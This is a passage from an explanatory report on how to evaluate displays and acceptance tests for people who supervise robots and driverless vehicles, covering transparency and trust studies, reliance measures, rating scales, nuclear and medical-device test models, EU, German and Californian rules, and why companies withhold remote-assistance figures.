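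Another experiment tested the map and the video separately and together. In a simulated maze, when the two were in separate windows, people were faster with the map alone than with both. When the two were combined in one display, adding the video did not slow people down, and in a real corridor people were faster with the combined display than with either source alone. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that separate sources compete for attention while combined ones support each other. The results are a good reason to test a display with each element removed, because a video window that looks useful may be slowing people down.

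The combined display also helped when commands took effect late. People using it with a half-second delay finished about as quickly as people using separate windows with no delay. But a better display only partly makes up for a slow link. With no delay, people using the combined display had 84% fewer collisions than people using separate windows, but with a one-second delay they had only 27% fewer.

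In the search of the real building, the test closest to a working mission, the displays did not differ significantly in total time or number of objects found. The researchers noticed that novices had trouble driving the robot and moving its camera with a joystick, and wondered whether their results sometimes reflected "thumb dexterity".

All six experiments tested driving. They are good evidence for combining map and video when someone has to steer a robot, and their results match the finding on sensor fusion at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. They provide much less evidence about an agent who answers a question about a stopped car and never steers it.

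### Mixed reality and a weak baseline

Mixed-reality headsets add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real room. In *HORUS*, Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) used one to put a miniature map in front of an operator in charge of two small robots. The operator can walk around the map, check each robot's battery and camera, and give each one a destination to drive to by itself.

Ten people used the HORUS interface to find five tags hidden in offices along a corridor. Another ten did the same task with the same headset, but saw only a large camera picture and drove the robots by hand, one at a time. The HORUS group finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, compared with 11 minutes 17 seconds for the other group, and rated their interface as more usable (82 out of 100, compared with 69).

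The large difference in time doesn't show that mixed reality helped. Both groups wore headsets, but only the HORUS group had a map and robots that could drive themselves. An operator who can send one robot down the corridor while steering another should finish sooner on any kind of screen. The HORUS group also had 18 minutes of training, while the other group had 7. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary monitor with the same map and commands.

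Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 with HORUS and 2.48 without it on a scale from 1 to 5. With only ten people per group, however, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 lower to 0.7 higher with HORUS, so the study can't show that the workloads were equal. Adekoya and colleagues emphasise that frustration was significantly lower with HORUS (p = 0.04), but their published averages and standard deviations give a weaker result (p of about 0.09). Mental demand was higher with HORUS, at 3.1 compared with 2.5 without it.

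### Showing a robot's reasoning

A display can also show why a robot is doing something. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model with three levels of such information, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A delivery robot might show the following.

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | "Stopped. Plan: use the next ramp." |
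| 2 | Reasoning | "A van is blocking this ramp." |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | "Arrival with 15% charge. The next ramp may also be blocked." |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested how the transparency of software affected people who used it to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intent. When the display showed more levels of transparency, people performed better, trusted the software more and found it more usable, and their workload and response times did not rise.

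*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a US Army study, had less clear results. Forty-five students, 15 per group, watched a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers. The first group saw the vehicle's status, the second also saw hazards and helpful areas around it, and the third also saw predictions and uncertainty.

| Group | Trust before (11–77) | Trust after | Awareness score |
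|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 | 78% |
| Surroundings added | 57.2 | 60.7 | 78% |
| Predictions and uncertainty added | 61.5 | 60.1 | 76% |

Trust rose only in the second group. The change in trust differed between the groups overall (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. On a second questionnaire given before and after, trust again rose only in the second group, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.677). The awareness scores came from four questions that every group could answer from its display. An overall test on these questions was significant, but no follow-up comparison was, and the averages were almost identical.

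Boyce and colleagues left some questions out of that analysis because they considered them unfair to the first group. When asked which type of hazard the vehicle had last passed through, the first group scored 37% and the others scored about 80%. This difference counts against the first group's display, which left hazards out, only if the supervisor's job requires knowing about them. Otherwise, it only confirms that the other displays showed hazards.

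### When higher trust is good

The students in the Army study watched and answered questions but never had to decide whether to follow the vehicle's advice. So even if the second group's trust really rose, the study can't show whether that would have helped them. Boyce and colleagues repeat a principle from earlier research that appropriate trust matters more than high trust.

Trust questionnaires usually have people rate statements about a machine, and a high total means only that they feel positive about it. In one of the Army study's questionnaires, people instead estimated what percentage of the time the robot would act as it should. This is more useful because an evaluator can compare the estimate with the robot's record. Someone who says 95% about a robot that succeeds 75% of the time trusts it too much, and a display that lowers the estimate to 80% has made it more accurate.

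Behaviour gives more direct evidence. The evaluator records whether people accept a machine's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, use these terms:

| | Supervisor accepts the advice | Supervisor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

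Suppose driving software proposes 100 plans, of which 75 are right. With the old display, supervisors accept 60 of the right plans and 10 of the wrong ones. With a new display, they accept 72 of the right plans and 18 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 79, and supervisors would probably report more trust. But their ability to tell right plans from wrong ones has hardly changed (d′ goes from 1.10 to 1.17), and they have mostly become more willing to accept plans. If accepting a wrong plan does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the new display is worse.

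Acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. A supervisor with six requests waiting may approve a plan she doubts because she has no time to check it. An evaluator should therefore vary the reliability of the advice while keeping the pace of work the same. If people accept advice just as often when it is right 60% of the time as when it is right 95% of the time, then regardless of their questionnaire answers, they aren't adjusting their reliance to the machine's reliability.

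### Explanations and reliance

Tatasciore and colleagues tested reliance by having 131 students each decide 200 times whether to accept software's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission. The software was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software factored in conditions such as the environment and what effect it predicted they would have. With this explanation, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust.

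About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall effect on accuracy. When the software was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

The benefit of explanations is not always this clear. Two earlier studies co-authored by Tatasciore and Loft found that explanations made people more willing to agree with advice, and helped them accept correct advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice. In another study they cite, explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. A long explanation may look convincing to someone who doesn't check it.

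In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found a similar danger with people who supervised a three-vehicle convoy and received suggestions for changing its route. When people had information only about their current route, seeing the software's reasoning made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again, and their trust matched the software's reliability less well. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, seeing the reasoning made little difference. An explanation therefore seems most useful when it supplies something the supervisor can't already see.

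Results for displaying uncertainty are particularly inconsistent. According to a review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, trust rose in Mercado's experiment only when the display included uncertainty, while in another experiment it rose when the display included reasoning, and adding uncertainty had no further effect. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports no further rise in trust from adding uncertainty. These results are less puzzling if raising trust is the wrong goal, since a display that shows the robot may be wrong should lower trust in some situations and raise it in others.

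The newest evidence also favours short explanations. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who shared control of an assistive robot that had to infer their goal. When the robot showed or spoke its guess, it matched people's intentions better and they made fewer corrections. Showing its full set of probabilities didn't consistently improve either the match or their trust. The drop in corrections is good here because the robot more often did what people wanted. In a study that counted only corrections, it could mean people had stopped checking.

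### What an alert adds

Kaber compared three drone displays in an experiment in which 48 people each used one display. The plainest display showed readings such as speed without their normal range. The middle one added the range, and the best one also showed an icon when a reading was outside it.

| Display | Abnormal readings noticed | Average time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 81% | 9.7 s |
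| Range added | 92% | 9.8 s |
| Range and icon | 95% | 4.1 s |

The range seems to have helped people notice more problems, and the icon helped them notice sooner. The difference between 92% and 95% was not significant, but saving almost six seconds could allow people to intervene in time. The best display also had the lowest workload, 37 out of 100, compared with 44 and 49.

Some of its advantages came from automation and had little to do with presentation. For example, one tool read a target's coordinates for the user, which cut the average error to zero. The icon also helps only with problems the software detects. Before accepting such a display, an evaluator should include trials in which a reading goes wrong and no icon appears, because people who have learned to wait for the icon might do worse than people who never had one.

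### Checklists

Live comparisons are slow and expensive, so evaluators often start by checking a display against published guidelines. A checklist from Kaber's research for NASA has about 300 criteria for drone displays, covering features such as maps and alarms. A novice can complete it in about two and a half hours, and the score is the percentage of criteria that the display fails. Earlier work on control displays suggested that a display meeting 80% of its guidelines needs no further revision.

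That threshold is risky if every criterion counts equally. A display could fail 60 of 300 criteria and still pass, even if one of the failures was a stop button that operators could not find. Kaber acknowledges that some guidelines conflict and that little evidence shows which ones affect performance most. An evaluator should therefore mark some criteria as essential and reject any display that fails one of them, whatever its total score.

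Expert judgement predicted the order of the three drone displays. Before the experiment, three specialists judged that the displays satisfied 22%, 67% and 100% of a set of general usability principles, and people's knowledge of the drone's state followed the same order (82%, 91% and 95%). This was an easy test, since the researchers had deliberately built a bad, a middling and a good display. Even so, the specialists' scores didn't show which tasks would improve. People took about as long to notice a warning or fix an alarm with the middle display as with the worst one.

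### The Modified Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots have long used the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how an aircraft handles. Donmez, Cummings and colleagues adapted it so that supervisors can rate their displays, in *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*. After using a display, the supervisor answers up to three questions in a flowchart: whether she can complete the mission safely, whether the display helps, and whether it helps her change the plan. Each answer leads to another question or to a short list of faults, from which she picks the fault that fits best.

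| Rating | Verdict | Faults described |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Acceptable | None, or matters of preference |
| 3–4 | Improvement warranted | Inflexible or insufficient help with decisions |
| 5–8 | Improvement required | Too many steps, scattered information, poor support for switching tasks, alerts that fail to direct attention |
| 9–10 | Redesign mandatory | Confusing controls, or critical information missing or too slow to find |

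Sixty students used an early version of the scale to rate their displays after working for 15 minutes with one simulated drone or four ground robots. Of the 57 who reported faults, 86% said the scale had helped, and 32% said they could not have found the faults without it. These are opinions, and the study had no comparison group without the scale. The relation between input errors and ratings is better evidence. None of the 16 students who made several input errors rated their display acceptable, compared with nine of the other 44.

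Half of the students used a version of the scale rewritten for their mission, with questions such as whether they could locate victims. Nine of the 15 who used this version for the ground robots reported that they could not place destinations accurately on the map. None of the 15 with the general version mentioned this. Rewriting the scale takes extra work but seems worthwhile when only a few operators are available. Donmez and colleagues recommend collecting objective measures as well. They did not test whether the scale works better than an expert review.

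### Which faults need live trials

Checklists work best for finding faults that are visible on the equipment itself. In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its GPS lost the satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position without it. The indicator showing this change was tiny, and the alarm sounded briefly in the chart room instead of on the bridge, where the watch officer stood. A reviewer using a checklist could have found both problems while the ship was in port.

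Rating scales are better at finding faults that annoy users, such as slow menus or robots that stop just short of their destinations, but poor at finding faults that users don't notice. In 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot moved to a second, nearly identical console. The same lever controlled airspeed in one mode and the camera in the other, and the pilot had forgotten to match the lever positions on the two consoles before switching. The rating scale has an entry for confusing controls, but a pilot who has finished an uneventful shift without switching consoles has no reason to choose it.

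| Fault | Cheapest method likely to find it |
|---|---|
| A reading has no normal range beside it | Checklist |
| An alarm sounds where nobody is sitting | Checklist, used in the actual control room |
| A common command takes too many steps | Rating scale |
| Supervisors don't know what a lever does in another mode | Walkthrough or prediction test |
| Video distracts people from the map | Live trial with and without the video |
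| An explanation makes people accept wrong advice | Live trial with planted wrong advice |
| Supervisors wait for an alert that never comes | Live trial with an unannounced failure |

The last three faults concern how people use a display, which may still look excellent to a reviewer and feel pleasant to use. Running the cheap methods first makes sense because each supervisor can face a failure for the first time only once, and a company shouldn't use that one chance to test a display that still has unlabelled readings.

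## What must be shown before a system is accepted for use

A comparison can show that one display is better than another, but the better display may not be good enough. Accepting a control station means deciding that the people who will work there can do the job safely with the finished equipment. An evaluator needs a pass mark set in advance and a test that resembles the job to make that decision.

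Engineers often use nine technology readiness levels to rate a technology's maturity. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), a study of automatic train operation from the EU's railway research programme, strongly recommends rating human and organisational readiness as well. A robot may drive well long before its future supervisors have seen more than a prototype of their screens.

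### Critical tasks and pass marks

The evaluator first lists the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. How often a task occurs is a poor guide to whether it is critical. Waymo's agents check whether cars are clean and suggest paths around obstacles, but only the second task is critical, because a bad path could put a car somewhere dangerous. At a delivery-robot station, critical tasks would include stopping a robot that is heading for a person, answering a question that lets a robot move, and reporting an injury.

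Some critical tasks are less obvious. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* used interviews with 13 local safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, to compile 105 scenarios for remote operation. The list is a good start, but these experts know one site, so a company would have to add cases from its own logs and hazard analysis.

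Each critical task then needs a pass mark, set before testing. In the earlier example of a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second, 85% of the supervisor's responses came in time when there was no delay. If the pass mark were 99%, the station would fail at that speed but pass if the robot slowed to 1 metre per second. A company that chose its pass mark after seeing the results might decide that 85% was enough.

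### Two worked models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide, NUREG-0711, to review control room designs. Designers first check that the displays and controls support every task. They then run an "integrated system validation", in which crews handle normal work, equipment failures and accidents on a high-fidelity simulator. The crews must resemble the plant's real operators, so the designers can't serve as the test crews. The guide separates pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones, which help explain a result. If a robot station were tested this way, a low workload rating could not make up for an operator's failure to stop the robot when needed.

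The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes a smaller test for medical devices. At least 15 people from each user group perform the critical tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions and with the training real users would get. Evaluators watch them and then ask about each mistake. For a robot control station, the two models would require roughly the following.

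| | Nuclear model | Medical-device model |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The whole station, including robots, link and procedures, in quiet periods, overloads and failures | Every critical task, such as stopping the right robot |
| Who takes part | Complete shifts of trained supervisors | At least 15 people from each group, such as remote assistants and remote drivers |
| Equipment | A simulator that reproduces real delays and faults | The final screens, controls and instructions |
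| How it passes | Every pass/fail measure meets its limit | The remaining risk is acceptable after analysis of each mistake; no fixed success rate |
| After a failure | Record it, correct it and test the correction | Find the cause, change the design if that would reduce the risk, and test again |
| In service | Monitor performance and review changes | Investigate complaints and report serious incidents |

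A test with 15 people is large enough to find common faults but too small to prove that failures are rare. If one supervisor in five has trouble with a button, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will. But if one supervisor in ten fails to stop a robot, there is still about a 20% chance that all 15 will succeed. A robot company should therefore use the medical-device test to find faults, then run a larger test of the whole system, as in the nuclear model, to decide whether the station passes.

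Both models require an explanation for each failure. Suppose three of 24 supervisors don't stop a robot in time. "Human error" would not be a sufficient explanation. Recordings and interviews might show that two people selected the wrong robot because the tiles had just changed order, while the third expected the robot to stop by itself. A fixed tile order would help the first two, but the third needed an earlier alert or a slower robot. After making these changes, the company would have to repeat the test with new people.

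### Will the results hold at work?

Driving-simulator researchers distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has relative validity if two displays tested in it rank in the same order as they would in the real world. It has absolute validity if the measurements themselves also match those from the real world. Relative validity is enough for choosing between displays, but testing a display against a pass mark requires absolute validity.

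A station that passes in the simulator could fail at work if supervisors respond more slowly with real robots. Suppose their median response time is 1.5 seconds in the simulator and 2 seconds with real robots, perhaps because the real video is less clear. With the same spread of times as before and a limit of 2.5 seconds, the share of responses made in time falls from 85% to 67%. The display that did better in the simulator might still be the better one at work.

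Even the ranking of interfaces can differ between simulation and real use. The combined map and video display clearly beat separate windows in a simulated maze, but it had no significant advantage in total time or objects found in a real building. A company can check its own simulator by repeating some trials with real machines. May Mobility already trains its remote staff in simulation, then with live vehicles on non-public roads, and then on public roads under supervision. If it recorded the same measures at each stage, it could test whether simulator scores predict performance on the road.

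Some skills also take longer to learn than a short test reveals. In Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026), people learning to drive trains remotely picked up the basic skills quickly but had trouble with situation awareness, estimating distances and braking to stop at a target. Many of them would pass a test of basic control too soon. More training or better equipment might help with distances, and a test should let the company determine which it needs.

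Students are convenient participants, but their results are a poor basis for accepting a system. They may do worse than trained staff because they know less, or better because they are rested and haven't spent years working with reliable automation. It would be better to test the people who will do the job, in the places where they will do it. For Waymo, this would mean including agents in the Philippines, who work with a longer delay than those in the United States.

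They should also take the test at different points in a shift. NUREG-0711 lists fatigue and time of day among the conditions to consider when choosing test scenarios. An hour-long trial at ten in the morning shows little about how they will perform in the eleventh hour of a 12-hour Aurora night shift. Planted test requests can cover those hours without a separate session.

Finally, a software update can make a test out of date by changing the work that agents do. In 2022, about 90% of the work of Motional's agents involved unusual static obstacles. Other tasks now make up 94% of the job, but a 100-scene test built to match the 2022 work would have only about ten scenes for them. After each release, a company should check whether the mix of requests has changed, retest any critical task that the release affects, and replace scenes that agents no longer encounter.

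### Duties to provide a control and duties to prove that it works

Most current rules on supervision are closer to requiring a control, such as a stop button, than to requiring evidence that people use it in time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

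Article 14 doesn't require oversight to be tested on people, though it is hard to see how else anyone could show that it is effective. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, but it doesn't require supervisors to take part. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft largely to their own approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't directly bind a robotaxi centre.

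The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery such as driverless warehouse trucks. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop or start the machine, and move it to a safe position. The information must give the supervisor a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert her to dangers that need her intervention. An evaluator could test this by asking supervisors what the machine is doing, but the regulation leaves it to the manufacturer to devise such a test.

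Germany has separate rules for supervising driverless vehicles and for driving vehicles remotely. Since 2021, its law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person called the technical supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A regulation in force since 1 December 2025 allows trained drivers to drive approved vehicles remotely on public roads in approved areas, as part of a five-year trial.

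| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Control or function to provide | Evidence about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective; no set user test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Remote information, alerts, stop, start and safe position | No set user test |
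| German law on driverless vehicles | In force | A technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle | Qualifications |
| German remote-driving regulation | In force as a five-year trial | An approved vehicle and control station | Qualifications and training |
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Ability to immobilise the vehicle; emergency telephone line | Training and certification; a safety case that covers delays |
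| US federal rules | No standard for remote assistance | None specific to remote assistance | None specific to remote assistance |

The last row is based on findings from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with emergency services, but this does not set a standard.

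### California's test of the telephone line

California comes closest to requiring proof. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to have a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the company must also state the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that operations can cope with these delays. The DMV's requirements for remote staff apply to vehicles in commercial service as well as those being tested.

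The safety case must also describe how the data on the assistant's screen promotes situation awareness. A company could meet that requirement with a paragraph about its camera views, but a freeze test like SAGAT would show whether assistants understand the scene.

The clearest performance standard is for emergency calls. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, using staff who have situation awareness of the vehicle.

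The time limit is easier to check than awareness. Someone who answers in ten seconds but then takes four minutes to find the car has met only the time limit. An evaluator could place unannounced calls, ask where the car is and what is blocking it, and time the first correct answer. Some of these calls should come during a surge of other requests, since calls during a quiet period would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco.

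Most of the other requirements concern qualifications. Remote staff need training, certification and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign. The state also requires 50,000 test miles with a driver on board before a company can test an ordinary car without one. Those miles may show little about remote staff, because the driver in the car can deal with many problems herself.

The regulator can now limit a service's number of vehicles, hours or area, or require a driver in the car under certain conditions. Previously, it could only allow the service or suspend or revoke its permit. A company whose remote staff pass every test except the one for surges could therefore start with a smaller fleet.

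### Industry guidance and the Waymo audit

In the United States, the main guidance for remote assistance comes from industry. AVSC's 2023 best practice distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, gives examples of triggers and useful data, and offers suggestions for training. In August 2026, AVSC added a second document on qualifying staff, evaluating them after training, retraining them and measuring their performance, as well as on interface design and operators' well-being. Both documents are voluntary, and the announcement of the second mentions no required accuracy or response time for staff.

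Standards for drones have a similar gap. ASTM's *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors* proposes minimum requirements for stations whose crews control automated drones beyond visual line of sight. It leaves to other documents any requirements specific to flying several drones at once, which is where questions about fan-out arise.

TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 against the 2023 AVSC practice. The auditors also checked whether the work counted as remote assistance and examined Waymo's safety case programme. Waymo (2025) reported that both programmes met the relevant guidance, but its announcement included no error rates or response times.

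The audit is therefore weak evidence that agents answer correctly or that the centre can handle a surge. Waymo announced it in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco power cut and two months before the wrong answer in Austin. Neither event means that TÜV SÜD did poor work, since a company can perfectly follow a procedure that turns out to be inadequate.

The safety case audit has a similar limit. It covered how Waymo creates claims, gathers evidence and manages the process, so it does not show that an outsider found the evidence for a particular service convincing. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, suggests that regulators ask whether an applicant's service has passed a safety case audit by competent, independent auditors. A "yes" would be more useful if the auditors also had to report what they tested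 and which critical tasks people failed.

For now, Waymo largely judges its own readiness. Waymo (2025) describes criteria for deciding before deployment whether the remaining risk is "acceptably low". The company then checks its predictions against data from the road. This process is sensible, but outsiders can't repeat the check for remote assistance without knowing how often the cars get help and how often that help is wrong.

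### Why companies don't publish how often cars need help

None of the seven companies that Markey asked would disclose the frequency. Waymo and Tesla called the figures trade secrets, and Waymo added that competitors could use them to follow its engineering progress. Nuro warned that detailed answers could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies don't measure it in a standard way. Aurora wrote only that its frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures. Motional described how its mix of requests had changed but not how many there were, and Zoox pointed to its public crash reports.

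Waymo also considers the number of requests uninformative, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. Suppose a car sends 100 requests and resolves 80 by itself. Of the other 20, an agent confirms the car's plan in 15, and the car changes its plan in five. A company could report 100, 20 or 5 cases of "help". May Mobility is right that undefined figures mislead, but this is a reason to agree on definitions and publish all three numbers.

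Critics suspect that companies withhold the figures because disclosure would make their systems look less capable. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, citing Wired, quotes Mary Cummings, who worked on several of the drone experiments described earlier, as saying that the figures would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". Markey's office similarly argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* says that Markey plans a bill to force disclosure and wants NHTSA to examine remote assistance.

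The critics have the better case for disclosure, but they infer too much from the rate of help requests. A car that often requests help may be cautious, and one that never does may be failing to stop for school buses. The companies' motive for withholding the figures is impossible to judge while the figures stay private. Their commercial concern is reasonable for detailed engineering data, but less so for quarterly totals published after a delay.

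Europe's Rail reported a survey of 519 European rail passengers, who accepted trains without staff on board much less readily than trains with staff. The researchers considered robust remote assistance and clear communication essential to keeping public trust.

### Records that would allow an outside assessment

After the power cut, Waymo first claimed confidentiality, then told California's utilities regulator how many long stops its cars had made. Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 of its vehicles operated there at some point. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

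The number of stops counted also depends on the definition used. Waymo noted that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so that figure overstates how many were caused by dark signals. California's new rules require companies to report an "immobilisation" only if a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Fewer than 64 of the stops ended in retrieval, and some of those cars were parked out of traffic. Under the new definition, almost all of the stops would go unreported, including any in which a car waited ten minutes for an agent's answer.

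The new reports must state how long each vehicle was immobilised, what people tried before moving it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They will still reveal some failures of remote assistance, but not cases where a car acted on a wrong answer without getting stuck. An outside evaluator would need fuller records.

| Record | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|
| Miles, trips and operating hours by city | The rate behind any count |
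| Requests by type, and how many the car resolved before an answer | How often cars depend on people |
| Answers that changed the car's plan | How often people influence the driving |
| Median response time, slowest 1% and worst hour | Whether the centre copes with surges |
| Wrong answers in audits and planted tests, and how many the car rejected | How often a mistake could reach the road |
| Stop commands and remote-driving sessions, including uneventful ones | Override reliability and crash rates |
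| Long stops and violations without a request | How often cars fail to ask |
| Dates of software and interface changes | Whether an earlier test still applies |

Companies could publish totals with common definitions and give the detailed logs to a regulator or auditor in confidence. The auditor would then have to choose its own sample of sessions, because a company choosing them could leave out the worst ones.
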